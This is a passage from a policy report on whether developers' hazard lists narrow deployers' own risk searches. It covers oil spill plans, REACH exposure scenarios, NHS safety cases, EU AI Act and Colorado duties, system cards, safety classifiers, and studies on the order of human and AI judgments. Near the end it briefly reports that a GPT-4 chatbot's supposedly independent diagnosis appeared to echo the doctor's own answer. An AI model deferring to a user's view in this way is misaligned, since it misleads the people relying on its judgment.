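Companies also have good reasons to share plans. Wolfarth points out that nothing is fundamentally wrong with planning a similar response to similar disasters. The five companies drilled in the same waters, and the plans identified clean-up contractors and stocks of equipment. However, when BP's methods failed, the other companies had nothing better in their plans. BSEE's *OESC meeting minutes* (2011) record that the US government introduced new requirements for containing blowouts after the spill.

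### Chemical suppliers' stated assumptions

Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, suppliers of many hazardous substances must also tell users the conditions under which they consider a substance safe. The supplier attaches these conditions, called an exposure scenario, to the safety data sheet. A scenario for a solvent might assume that people use it for up to four hours a day in a room with extraction fans.

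A factory that receives the scenario has to check whether its use fits. The Chemical Industries Association's *Uses and Exposure Scenarios* mentions "scaling", a method that can help a factory show that the scenario still covers slightly different conditions. If the scenario doesn't include its use, the factory can ask the supplier to add it, as DGUV's *Extended safety data sheet (eSDS)* explains. If that fails, the factory may have to write its own chemical safety report. The factory can therefore compare the supplier's assumptions with its own workplace, which a bare list of hazards wouldn't allow.

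The European Chemicals Agency's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018) covers inspections of 898 companies in 29 countries, including 519 that used chemicals in their own work. About a quarter of these users had received no exposure scenario, and 92% of those hadn't asked why. The inspectors didn't choose a representative sample, so the percentages may not hold for Europe as a whole.

| Users that had received a scenario | Share |
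|---|---|
| Considered it relevant to their use | 98% |
| Worked outside its conditions | 10% |
| Added safety measures of their own | 46% |

The 46% shows that many users do more than follow the supplier's instructions. But most of the added measures gave workers further protection from exposures the supplier had already considered, so they aren't evidence that users found new hazards. Employers also have duties under workplace safety law and might have taken these measures anyway.

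The 10% that worked outside the supplier's conditions were about 36 companies, and only one of them had written its own safety report for this reason. The others may not all have needed one, because the law allows exemptions. Only about eight users called the scenarios irrelevant, so most of the 36 must have thought a scenario relevant without keeping to its conditions. Inspectors could find these mismatches because the assumptions were stated, but stating them often wasn't enough to make the companies deal with the mismatches.

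Some of the suppliers' conditions were also hard to check. Inspectors complained of vague standard phrases and of requirements that users could not verify, such as the percentage by which a ventilation system reduces exposure. A third of the suppliers that provided figures sent out data sheets with more than ten scenarios, so customers had to search for the right one.

Suppliers passed mistakes down the supply chain too. In 63% of the cases inspectors checked, the scenarios were exact copies from the original manufacturer's or importer's safety report. ECHA examined 50 such reports and found recurring faults, including wrong exposure estimates and missing safety measures. Inspectors also reported that companies sometimes broke workplace safety law by following a supplier's instructions. A hospital that buys an AI product could face the same problem, because the seller may pass on, unchanged,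 the hazard list that the underlying model's developer supplied.

### Was the list to blame?

The effect of receiving a list can't be isolated in these cases, because cost, weak incentives or lack of skill could explain most of the failures equally well. Some comparisons within the cases help to distinguish the possible causes.

If NHS organisations treated a manufacturer's safety case as a substitute for their own, they would write fewer of their own when they had the manufacturer's. The survey shows the opposite. Where the manufacturer's safety case was on record, the deployer had written one for

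17.3 / (17.3 + 8.7) ≈ 67%

of deployments. Where it wasn't, the figure was

4.6 / (4.6 + 70.1) ≈ 6%.

The survey doesn't prove that a supplier's analysis encourages deployers to do their own, because well-run organisations probably collect both documents and old systems often have neither. But it gives no sign that deployers use the supplier's analysis in place of their own. The supplier's analysis could still narrow the hazards that deployers consider in their safety cases, whose contents the survey didn't cover.

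REACH inspectors asked companies in the middle of the supply chain what they had noticed about the information they received and whether they had told their supplier. The answers offer a way to distinguish failing to notice a gap from having no reason to report it.

| What the company had noticed | Legal position | Told the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| An unsuitable or unnecessary safety measure | Must tell the supplier | 98% of 45 |
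| Information missing from the data sheet | Must tell the supplier | 91% of 35 |
| A use the supplier hadn't covered | May tell the supplier | 30% of 110 |

Companies reported missing information almost as often as faulty measures when the law required them to report both. They were much less likely to report a use that the supplier's analysis didn't cover, because reporting it was optional. This suggests that people can notice a gap in a supplier's analysis and do nothing about it if nobody requires them to. Some companies may also have wanted to keep a use secret from their supplier. The figures exclude gaps that nobody noticed, so they can't show how often a supplier's document narrowed what companies looked for.

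Incentives also seem to have mattered in the Gulf. ExxonMobil's plan differed from the others mainly in having a 40-page appendix on dealing with the media, which included 13 ready-made press releases. The plan had nine pages on removing oil and five on protecting wildlife and other resources. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but ExxonMobil could evidently add to a standard plan when it saw a reason to.

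The companies may also have planned little for spills because they spent little on it and trusted their equipment. The Press Herald reported that they hired leading contractors to drill but smaller, less well-known firms to plan for spills. Markey told the hearing that the companies spent an average of $20 million a year on research into safety and spill response, or roughly 0.1% of their profits. Representative Joe Barton, who was more sympathetic to the industry, said that everyone had come to trust the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency. Companies that trusted it might have planned just as little for its failure even if they had not shared a template.

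Lack of skill is a plausible cause in the NHS, where clinical safety officers typically receive only 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. An officer who adds nothing to a manufacturer's hazard log might not have found many hazards without the log either. Lack of skill can't fully explain the Nimrod case, because the ministry had a specialist company to advise it.

The cases best fit the idea that an organisation narrows its search for hazards when it treats producing the document as its whole duty. The regulator approved spill plans that wrongly listed walruses, so the companies had little to gain from correcting them. A supplier's text makes it easier to meet the requirement without searching. AI deployers would be tempted to do the same if their customers or regulators accepted a copied hazard list as proof of a safety assessment.

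The NHS would be a good place to test this, because one manufacturer's hazard log can go to dozens of hospitals. Researchers could count the hazards each hospital added and compare them with the incidents staff later reported. Oskrochi and colleagues want NHS England to create a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety case reports and to help hospitals share their own assessments. That would make the study much easier, although hospitals could then copy one another's lists.

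## What must AI developers tell deployers, and what must deployers look for themselves?

Under England's health software standards, a hospital should assess a product itself even when the manufacturer has already done so. The European Union's AI Act divides the work similarly but requires less of the organisations that use AI. Developers of high-risk systems will have to warn these organisations of known dangers, but only some of the organisations will have to write their own assessments. Most of these duties start in December 2027 or later.

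### How hazard information travels under the AI Act

Under the Act, a vendor that builds a recruitment tool on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI becomes the provider of that tool, and a council that uses it to hire staff is the deployer. Hazard information then has to pass from the model's developer to the vendor, and from the vendor to the council.

The vendor has the heaviest duties because the Act treats recruitment AI as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. However, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. The vendor can't design a system that fixes a council's shortage of recruiters to read the applications, so it could leave that hazard out of its analysis.

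Under Article 13, the vendor must give the council instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, circumstances that may lead to risks, and the human oversight it needs. The council doesn't automatically get the vendor's full analysis, so it receives only part of a list that was already limited to risks the vendor could foresee and influence.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If they have reason to think that the system is dangerous even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. But Article 26 does not require them to search for unlisted hazards before launch.

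### Who must assess the effects on people's rights?

Article 27 requires only some deployers to do a search of this kind, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, they include public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. Banks and insurers also have to do one for certain uses, such as credit scoring. An ordinary company doesn't have to do one, even if it screens job applicants with the same tool as the council.

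| What the assessment must describe | Who has most of the answer |
|---|---|
| The work in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | Deployer, within the purpose the provider has set |
| How long and how often the deployer will use it | Deployer |
| Which groups of people it is likely to affect | Deployer |
| The specific risks of harm to those groups | Both, since the deployer must take the provider's information into account |
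| How people will oversee the system | Both, since the deployer must follow the provider's instructions |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it handles complaints | Deployer |

The assessment makes the deployer think about its own staff and the people it serves, which could reveal many unlisted hazards. But the provider still influences where the deployer looks. Pandit and Rintamäki (2024) point out in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* that the provider defines the intended purpose, partly through its instructions and sales material. A council that describes only the intended purpose could miss what happens when busy recruiters use the tool differently.

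Article 27 also allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider carried out. This saves work when two councils use a tool in nearly the same way, but it lets a deployer adopt somebody else's list with little searching of its own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's preamble, deployers could ask affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations for help, but they don't have to.

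### What model developers owe to those who build on their models

A vendor that builds on a general-purpose model gets its information under Article 53. The model's developer must tell the vendor enough to understand what the model can and can't do. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
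- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training data

Annex XII has no entry for hazards, failed tests or likely misuse. A developer has to mention some weaknesses to explain the model's limitations, but it can largely choose which ones. Developers of the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks, but the required reports go to the EU's AI Office rather than to vendors.

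An amending law that took effect in July 2026 comes closer to requiring a hazard list. If a company turns a general writing assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's original provider must then tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and let it test the assistant, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, companies that supply a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information they will provide. Regulators will be able to fine companies that break either rule.

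These changes give vendors a stronger right to ask questions, but a supplier can disclose only the failure modes it knows about. Some suppliers may also find it easier to forbid high-risk uses than to document how their systems fail in those uses.

### Which duties already apply?

The same law postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, explains that many of the technical standards and guidelines companies need weren't ready. The wording of Articles 9, 13, 26 and 53 did not change.

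| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Model developers' documentation for vendors (Article 53) | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Risk management, instructions, deployers' duties and rights assessments for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk management, instructions and deployers' duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
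| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A council that buys an established recruitment tool could wait until 2030 for the information that developers must supply with a new one from the end of 2027.

Only one duty in the table, the one on model documentation, applies in December 2026. Regulators have begun to enforce the rules for model developers. The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

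### The official template

The EU's template for the rights assessment is still a draft. The AI Office published it on 16 November 2026 and is collecting comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Its questions follow the structure of Article 27. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to turn into an easy-to-complete online tool.

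When deployers answer open-ended questions about who is affected and what could harm them, they have to find the hazards themselves. An online tool could change that if it offered ready-made answers or copied in text from the provider's instructions. The AI Office is looking for deployers to try the draft on their own systems. In these trials, it could count how many of the risks deployers write down are missing from the provider's instructions.

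Deployers may also reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. Pandit and Rintamäki found that 22 of the Act's 25 high-risk uses need one, and that the other three sometimes do. Nearly every deployer will therefore have text to copy. These assessments may soon follow a standard format too. European privacy regulators published a draft template with set fields in April (Liebermann, 2026, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*).

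Reusing the text makes sense when the two assessments address the same question, but it can carry an omission from one to the other. Privacy assessments often start from what could go wrong with data, such as unauthorised access or loss. A team that starts there could easily miss that a tool ranks good candidates too low, even if it stores every application securely.

### A comparison with Colorado

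Colorado's AI Act of 2024 linked developers' and deployers' documents more directly. As first passed, it required developers of high-risk systems to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable risks of unlawful discrimination, and to give deployers the material, such as model cards, that they needed for an impact assessment. Most deployers then had to do their own assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. Unlike the EU's rights assessment, this duty covered ordinary private employers as well as public bodies, but only for discrimination.

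Colorado's 2024 act exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from doing an impact assessment if they used the system as the developer intended and passed on any impact assessment the developer had given them. For these firms, the developer's list could replace the deployer's own search. That may be reasonable for a firm with no one able to do an assessment, but then nobody has to look for hazards that come from how the firm itself works. The legislature later postponed the act and debated rewriting it, so the 2024 text is useful as a model for such laws rather than as a guide to what Colorado requires now.

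### What a system card adds

Frontier developers publish much more about hazards than Annex XII requires. A vendor that wants to build a recruitment tool on Claude can learn from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 how Anthropic tested the model for factual errors and political bias. The vendor couldn't easily find this out alone.

The vendor would still have to work out what these results mean for hiring. If the model misreads an applicant's work history, the applicant may be rejected and never learn why, whereas a factual error in a chat is a nuisance that the user may notice. The chapters on biological weapons and cyberattacks would help little with a tool that only scores interview answers. The council at the end of the chain deals with the vendor, so it may never see the card.

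A shorter document might be more useful to people like the council's managers. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 people either a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits or a simple card with the main points. The participants, who included developers, compliance experts and members of the public, then wrote an email for or against the system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

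An email can be clear and persuasive without mentioning any risk from outside the card, so this result doesn't show that short documents keep people looking for other risks. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts found short cards easier to understand than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them. If a short card makes a system look less thoroughly checked, it might encourage readers to look further, though the experiment didn't test this.

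### The recruitment tool

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes a case in which assessors looked for hazards before they read the provider's risk file. The researchers, from Umeå University in Sweden, worked with an auditing firm to assess a recruitment tool for a municipality that was considering it. They name neither the municipality nor the vendor. Organisations in other countries already used the tool, but no outsider had reviewed it against the AI Act.

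The assessors began by diagramming how information moved through the tool. For each step, they recorded what went in, who or what changed it, and what came out. They relied on the vendor's documentation, a live demonstration and four interviews. Two interviewees worked for the vendor, and the other two were municipal employees who had encountered the tool when applying for jobs elsewhere.

The tool turned out to have two parts. A chatbot asked applicants a fixed series of questions and recorded the answers. A scoring system then translated and scored each answer, using either simple rules or a language-processing model made for that type of question. Sometimes the vendor sent the interview to outside human assessors instead. The tool added up the weighted scores and gave recruiters a ranked list.

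Next, the assessors went through the diagram step by step and asked where bias or misunderstanding could arise. The automatic scoring looked fairly safe, because the models saw one translated answer at a time and had few clues about the applicant's background. But they found several problems around it:

- The human assessors read the whole interview, so they had more opportunity to favour or reject people for irrelevant reasons.
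- Recruiters couldn't see whether a score came from a model or a person, although the system held this information.
- Applicants thought the friendly chatbot was judging them, and nobody told them that a person might do so.
- Recruiters could open the individual answers but couldn't change a score, so accepting the ranking took much less work than questioning it.

The last problem can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendations. The vendor stressed that its tool only supported recruiters, who made the decisions. But in a round with hundreds of applicants, a recruiter may only have time to work down the list.

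The assessors waited until this point to compare their findings with the vendor's risk file. The two matched on many points, and the vendor's tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most commonly used scoring models. But the file focused on the models' accuracy and fairness. Its tests and safeguards did not fully cover the human scoring or the danger that recruiters would rely too much on the ranking.

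A council that read only this file could have concluded that fairness was under control, because the main models had passed their tests. The tests were relevant but didn't cover the people who scored interviews or the recruiters who used the results.

The case shows that a provider's file can leave out important hazards that outsiders can find. It doesn't show that the assessors would have missed those hazards if they had read the file first, because no second team started with the file. The assessors had studied a good deal of the vendor's other documentation beforehand, so their search wasn't fully independent. Brännström and colleagues developed the method they were judging, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm. They also don't report whether the file contained hazards that their own analysis had missed.

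### The same tool in three workflows

The assessors then studied how the municipality hired people without the tool. They interviewed ten staff members and drew a similar diagram. For jobs with many applicants, recruiters watched videos the applicants had recorded, noted their skills and preferences, and matched them to vacancies. The videos emphasized how people looked and spoke, so this process already carried a risk of bias. The hiring manager took part only at the beginning and the end.

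Combining the two diagrams gave three ways to introduce the tool.

| Use of the tool | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Filter applicants, then discard the scores | Recruiters may not check the borderline applicants whom the tool rejects |
| Show the tool's score beside the recruiter's | No rule for what to do when the two disagree, so the recruiter's view may count for less |
| Replace the videos and draw up the shortlist | Recruiters choose from a list without having seen the applicants, and it is unclear who is responsible |

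The tool and its risk file are the same in all three rows, but the hazards differ. The vendor could warn customers in general terms about relying too much on rankings, but it couldn't know which of the three options this municipality would choose or how its staff would resolve a disagreement.

Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new record-keeping routines to its hiring process, and was using the report in staff training. People found the work demanding but useful, although the technical language put some off. The follow-up relied on interviews and didn't measure whether hiring became fairer, but it suggests that a deployer can learn about hazards in its own routines, including some that existed before the AI, by drawing a diagram of how the work is done.

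### What each side can and can't see

Developers generally know how they made a system, and deployers know where it will be used. The examples below are invented, but each could apply to a recruitment tool.

| Source of the hazard | Who is better placed to see it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | The model learned to prefer long answers |
| Internal tests | Developer | Scores for one type of question were unreliable |
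| Tendencies of the model | Developer | An update made the scores more generous |
| Users | Deployer | Many applicants write in their second language |
| Workflow | Deployer | Recruiters have two minutes for each applicant |
| Connected tools | Deployer | The applicant database deletes a warning attached to a score |
| Local law | Deployer | A public employer has to explain each rejection |
| Fallback procedures | Deployer | Nobody remembers how to draw up a shortlist when the tool breaks down |

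A deployer can test a model from the outside and may notice that long answers score well. But it sees only the cases it tries, and it probably won't know what caused the results. The developer can likewise ask a few customers about their work, but not thousands.

Developers and deployers can identify some hazards only by combining what they know. The recruitment vendor knew that people scored some interviews, and the municipality knew how much its recruiters would depend on the scores. The vendor could have regarded human scoring as a safeguard, while the municipality had no reason to ask about it. Deployers therefore need plain facts about how a system works, including facts that the developer doesn't consider hazardous.

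### When the list is part of the software

Some hazard lists take the form of a program. A safety classifier checks the messages that go into or come out of a model and sorts them into fixed categories of harm. For example, Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 14 categories, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. A typical classifier gives a message x a score s for each category k and blocks the message if at least one score reaches that category's threshold t:

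sₖ(x) ≥ tₖ for at least one k.

If a hazard isn't on the list, the classifier has no category for it and doesn't score it. Llama Guard has a category for false information about elections, such as the wrong date for voting, but none for false information about benefits, so it would probably label an answer that gives the wrong deadline for a claim "safe". Lowering the thresholds for blocking messages wouldn't solve this, because it would mostly block more messages that resemble the listed harms. Deployers can describe new categories to Llama Guard, but they have to think of the hazard first.

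A person using a hazard list can still notice a problem that isn't on it, but a classifier built from the list can't, and it may also keep staff from seeing the problem. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives 10,000 answers and staff read only the 40 that the classifier flags. Another 200 answers contain an outdated deadline, but staff never see them because the classifier didn't flag them. In the staff's records, 99.6% of the answers appear to be fine.

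Staff could find such errors by also reading a random sample of the answers that the classifier passed. About 2% of those contain the outdated deadline, so the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The reader also has to know the correct deadline, and so must understand benefits. The same sample has about a 10% chance of including an error that occurs in only one answer in 1,000. Deployers are more likely to learn of errors that rare from complaints, provided users realise the answer was wrong.

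## Does it help to search first and read the list afterwards?

Searching for hazards before reading the developer's list might keep the list from narrowing what a deployer looks for. The assessors of the recruitment tool looked for hazards before they opened the vendor's risk file, and people who added their own causes to a shortened fault tree judged it more accurately. Searching first could also backfire if people grow attached to their own list and take too little from a better one.

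No experiment seems to have compared searching before reading a hazard list with searching afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from studies of doctors, people searching medical images, fingerprint examiners and groups looking for ideas.

### Diagnostic software, early or late

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, tested Isabel, a program that turns a patient's symptoms into a list of possible diagnoses. They gave 16 written cases each to 67 medical students, 62 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 61 practising physicians in Canada.

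Everyone began with only the patient's basic details and main complaint, and wrote down possible diagnoses. The early group then used Isabel, revised their lists, read the rest of the case and revised again. The late group read the rest of the case and revised their lists before using Isabel.

Late use of the software worked better, even though it prompted fewer new ideas. It added 0.89 diagnoses to a list on average, against 2.32 for early use, but the right diagnosis ended up on the list in 30% of cases, against 25% for early use (95% confidence interval for the difference 1 to 8 percentage points).

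The late group's lists just before they used Isabel also show how people did with the whole case and no software.

| Right diagnosis on the list | Whole case, no software yet | Software early, then whole case | Whole case, then software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |

Students gained about as much whether they saw Isabel's suggestions early or late, while practising physicians seem to have gained only when they saw them late. Each group had only 30 to 37 people at each level, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Early suggestions did not appear to leave anyone worse off than having none. However, the results don't separate the diagnoses Isabel suggested from those it missed, so they can't rule out narrowing.

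Late users spent 189 seconds per case with the Isabel software, compared with 89 for early users. They also gave it more symptoms to work with, which probably improved its suggestions. A developer's list would not improve in this way, because it is the same document whenever a deployer reads it. Both groups wrote their own list at the start, so the experiment compares seeing suggestions after a glance at the case with seeing them after studying it. For a deployer, the equivalent comparison would be between reading the system card after a one-page project proposal and reading it after a full study of the service.

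An earlier study of Isabel suggests that people add to their own lists without removing anything from them. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, participants who used the program after writing their own list added at least one important diagnosis in 94 of 751 cases and deleted none, but they dropped important tests from their plans in 44 cases. Neither study had a group that reviewed their lists again without software, so participants might have made some of the additions anyway.

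An English experiment suggests, by contrast, that reading the list first may help more. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014), Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues had 297 family doctors diagnose nine simulated patients. Doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions were right in 69% of cases. Those who saw a list after giving their own diagnosis were right in 65%, and those with no list in 63%. Only the early list brought a statistically significant improvement over no list. It didn't detectably change how long doctors spent or how much they asked.

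Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that doctors form a few ideas within seconds, and that these ideas steer their questions and make them less open to later advice. But the full list always contained the right diagnosis, so the experiment couldn't show how reading it first affects the search for anything it omits. These doctors had also committed to a single answer, whereas the Canadians kept a list of possibilities. A deployer's hazard record is also a list, and deployers can add an entry without admitting that the others were wrong.

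### Cancers outside the marks

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) provides the closest test of unlisted items. Twenty people with no medical training learned to spot cancers in breast X-rays, with help from a computer that drew a red box around suspicious areas. They examined 1,000 images in each of two conditions. In one, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, participants searched the image and gave an answer, then saw any box and answered again.

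In each condition, 100 images contained a cancer. The computer marked 60 of these cancers correctly, put its box in the wrong place for 20 and drew no box for the other 20. The 40 cancers it did not mark correctly correspond to unlisted hazards.

People missed 21% of cancers when they searched first and 29% when the boxes appeared immediately. The improvement came from images with the box in the wrong place. If there was no box, the order made no clear difference. If the box was correct, people missed slightly more cancers when they searched first (11% instead of 6%).

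This pattern matters because a hazard list always directs attention to something, so it is more like a misplaced box than no box. But participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where, so some may have answered "yes" because the misplaced box made them believe they had missed something there. If that were the whole explanation, people who searched first should also have raised more false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image, and they didn't detectably do so.

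Knowing that help is coming can also make the first search less careful. In an experiment that Kunar cites, people who expected to see computer marks afterwards looked at less of the image than people who expected no help. This doesn't always happen, since the Iowa doctors who knew a card was coming considered more diagnoses than their colleagues. A team leader could reduce the risk by asking for the team's own list in writing before anybody opens the developer's documents.

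Some people who search first never read the list. When Kunar made the boxes optional after the first search, participants looked at them only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of cancers, against 26% when the boxes appeared automatically. In a trial of Isabel that Kostopoulou and colleagues mention, junior doctors sought and read its advice in only about 2% of cases. A deployer that plans to read the system card after its own search should set a date for doing so.

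### Experts with an AI's opinion

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. The early flags swayed radiologists whether the AI was right or wrong. For findings on which experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI's output first were correct slightly more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% and 90%.

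Judging first took no measurable extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the people who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where they disagreed with it, although it was more accurate than they were. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague about such disagreements.

Doctors revised far more in a later trial with a chatbot based on GPT-4, now an old model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) scored 70 US physicians on their diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after, while those who consulted the AI first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance. Answering first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, which could also be due to chance.

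Doctors who answered first improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion and lowered it in 12. The chatbot compared the two answers in writing and pointed out where they differed, and the doctors then had to revise or confirm their own. This may explain why they used the advice more than the radiologists did, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

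The order can influence the AI as well. The chatbot received each doctor's answer along with the case, and in the transcripts its supposedly independent analysis appeared to follow that answer. A deployer that asks a language model for a second hazard list should therefore leave its own list out of the prompt.

### Holding on to the first answer

Confidence makes people harder to persuade. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered questions and then saw an AI's answers. When the two disagreed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates lay about halfway between their own first estimates and the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure.

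People may also ignore good advice to protect their reputation. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. They accepted about 14% fewer recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. A safety team might play down hazards from the developer's list if each one looks like something the team should have found itself.

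Advice seldom leads specialists to replace a good first answer with a bad one. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that kidney doctors rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing an AI's suggestions. Their accuracy was 57.5% with the AI and 37.2% without it. The AI alone reached 77.1%, so the doctors left much of its help unused.

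The invented deployment with 36 listed and 24 unlisted hazards shows how much this stubbornness could cost. A team that searches first finds 18 listed and 12 unlisted hazards. Suppose it then adopts only a share a of the 18 listed hazards it missed. Its total is

30 + 18a.

Reading the list first gave 42 hazards, so searching first produces a higher total only if the team then adopts more than two thirds of the listed hazards it missed. If it adopted 5%, the rate at which the veterinary radiologists changed their minds, it would end up with about 31 hazards.

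| Unlisted hazards found after reading the list first | Total when reading first | Share of missed listed hazards a team must adopt for searching first to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 67% |
| 9 | 45 | 83% |
| 12 (no narrowing) | 48 | 100% |

The less a list narrows the search, the more completely a team has to use it afterwards for searching first to help. The medical students' results suggest that reading the list first would make a team miss no more than about 3 unlisted hazards in this example, which puts the threshold at 83% or higher. Searching first and then skimming the system card would probably be worse than reading it properly at the start. A team can avoid skimming by writing a response to every listed hazard, including a reason for each one it rejects. If the team wrote these responses first, they might replace its own search, but they can't do so once the search is finished.

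### Fingerprints

Forensic laboratories require this order of work. A fingerprint examiner must study the blurred print from a crime scene before seeing the clear print from a known person, because the clear print can suggest details that aren't in the blurred one. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print to an American named Mayfield. The first examiner had marked seven points in the crime-scene print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print.

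*Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory put more weight on a linear approach partly because of this error. Under this approach, examiners record what they see in the crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print, and document later changes separately. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an extended version for other kinds of evidence, in which experts start with the evidence itself and then receive other relevant information in an order that depends on how objective, relevant and potentially biasing it is. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet for doing this.

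Fingerprint examiners who search first still revise their markings a great deal. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014, *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*) used software that made 170 examiners mark a crime-scene print before it showed them the reference print. Examiners later added or deleted details in 90.3% of identifications, and every examiner made such changes. Some were probably improvements, because a second look at a blurred print can reveal real features. But in the one wrong identification, the examiner had added almost all the matching details after seeing the reference print.

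Without the earlier record, nobody could have seen where those details came from. Similarly, a deployer with a dated first list could later check which hazards its own staff had found and whether they had only rediscovered the developer's. Keeping one takes little extra time if the team is already writing down its findings.

All the examiners worked in the same order, so the study doesn't show that the order prevents errors. There is better evidence that expectations bias examiners than that this order helps. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines found an influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. Deployers also differ from examiners because they want the developer's list to change their final record, whereas an examiner's reading of the crime-scene print should depend on that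 print alone.

### Writing alone before talking

Groups that discuss their ideas from the start produce fewer of them. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* reports that four people talking together come up with about half as many ideas as four people working separately. Only one person can speak at a time, and some keep quiet for fear of what others will think.

The nominal group technique avoids much of this by having members write alone before they explain their answers to one another and rank them anonymously. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that it works only with a limited number of people and doesn't entirely prevent groupthink. The writing stage can be short: participants had seven minutes in *Empowering American Indian and Alaska Native youth to lead measurement development*, a project on how to measure young people's wellbeing.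 For a team of six, that would be 42 minutes of combined working time.

This is good evidence for collecting each person's list of hazards before a meeting. It is weaker evidence about when to read a system card, because nobody interrupts the reader or judges their ideas.

*Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* reports a more relevant experiment, in which people thought of uses for a shield or an umbrella, some with Google and some without. The researchers then pooled their answers into artificial groups of different sizes. Groups without Google always had a larger number of distinct ideas for the shield. For the umbrella, where Google was more helpful, groups of up to eight had more distinct ideas with it, while groups of nine or more had more without it. A shared source may therefore help a small team but reduce the variety of ideas across a whole sector, as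 in the example of the ten councils.

*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the order directly with 60 people who had to list arguments for a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own first. Those who began on their own listed 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Their ideas also overlapped less with GPT-4's (p = 0.006), which is partly inevitable, since they wrote the first three before seeing any of its suggestions.

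Writing first took 24% longer (711 seconds against 575) and produced 44% more ideas, so the extra time doesn't fully explain the gain. The groups didn't clearly differ in the variety within each person's list. Participants also didn't have to worry about whether their arguments were true, whereas a deployer can waste time on an imaginary hazard.

### When the warning should come first

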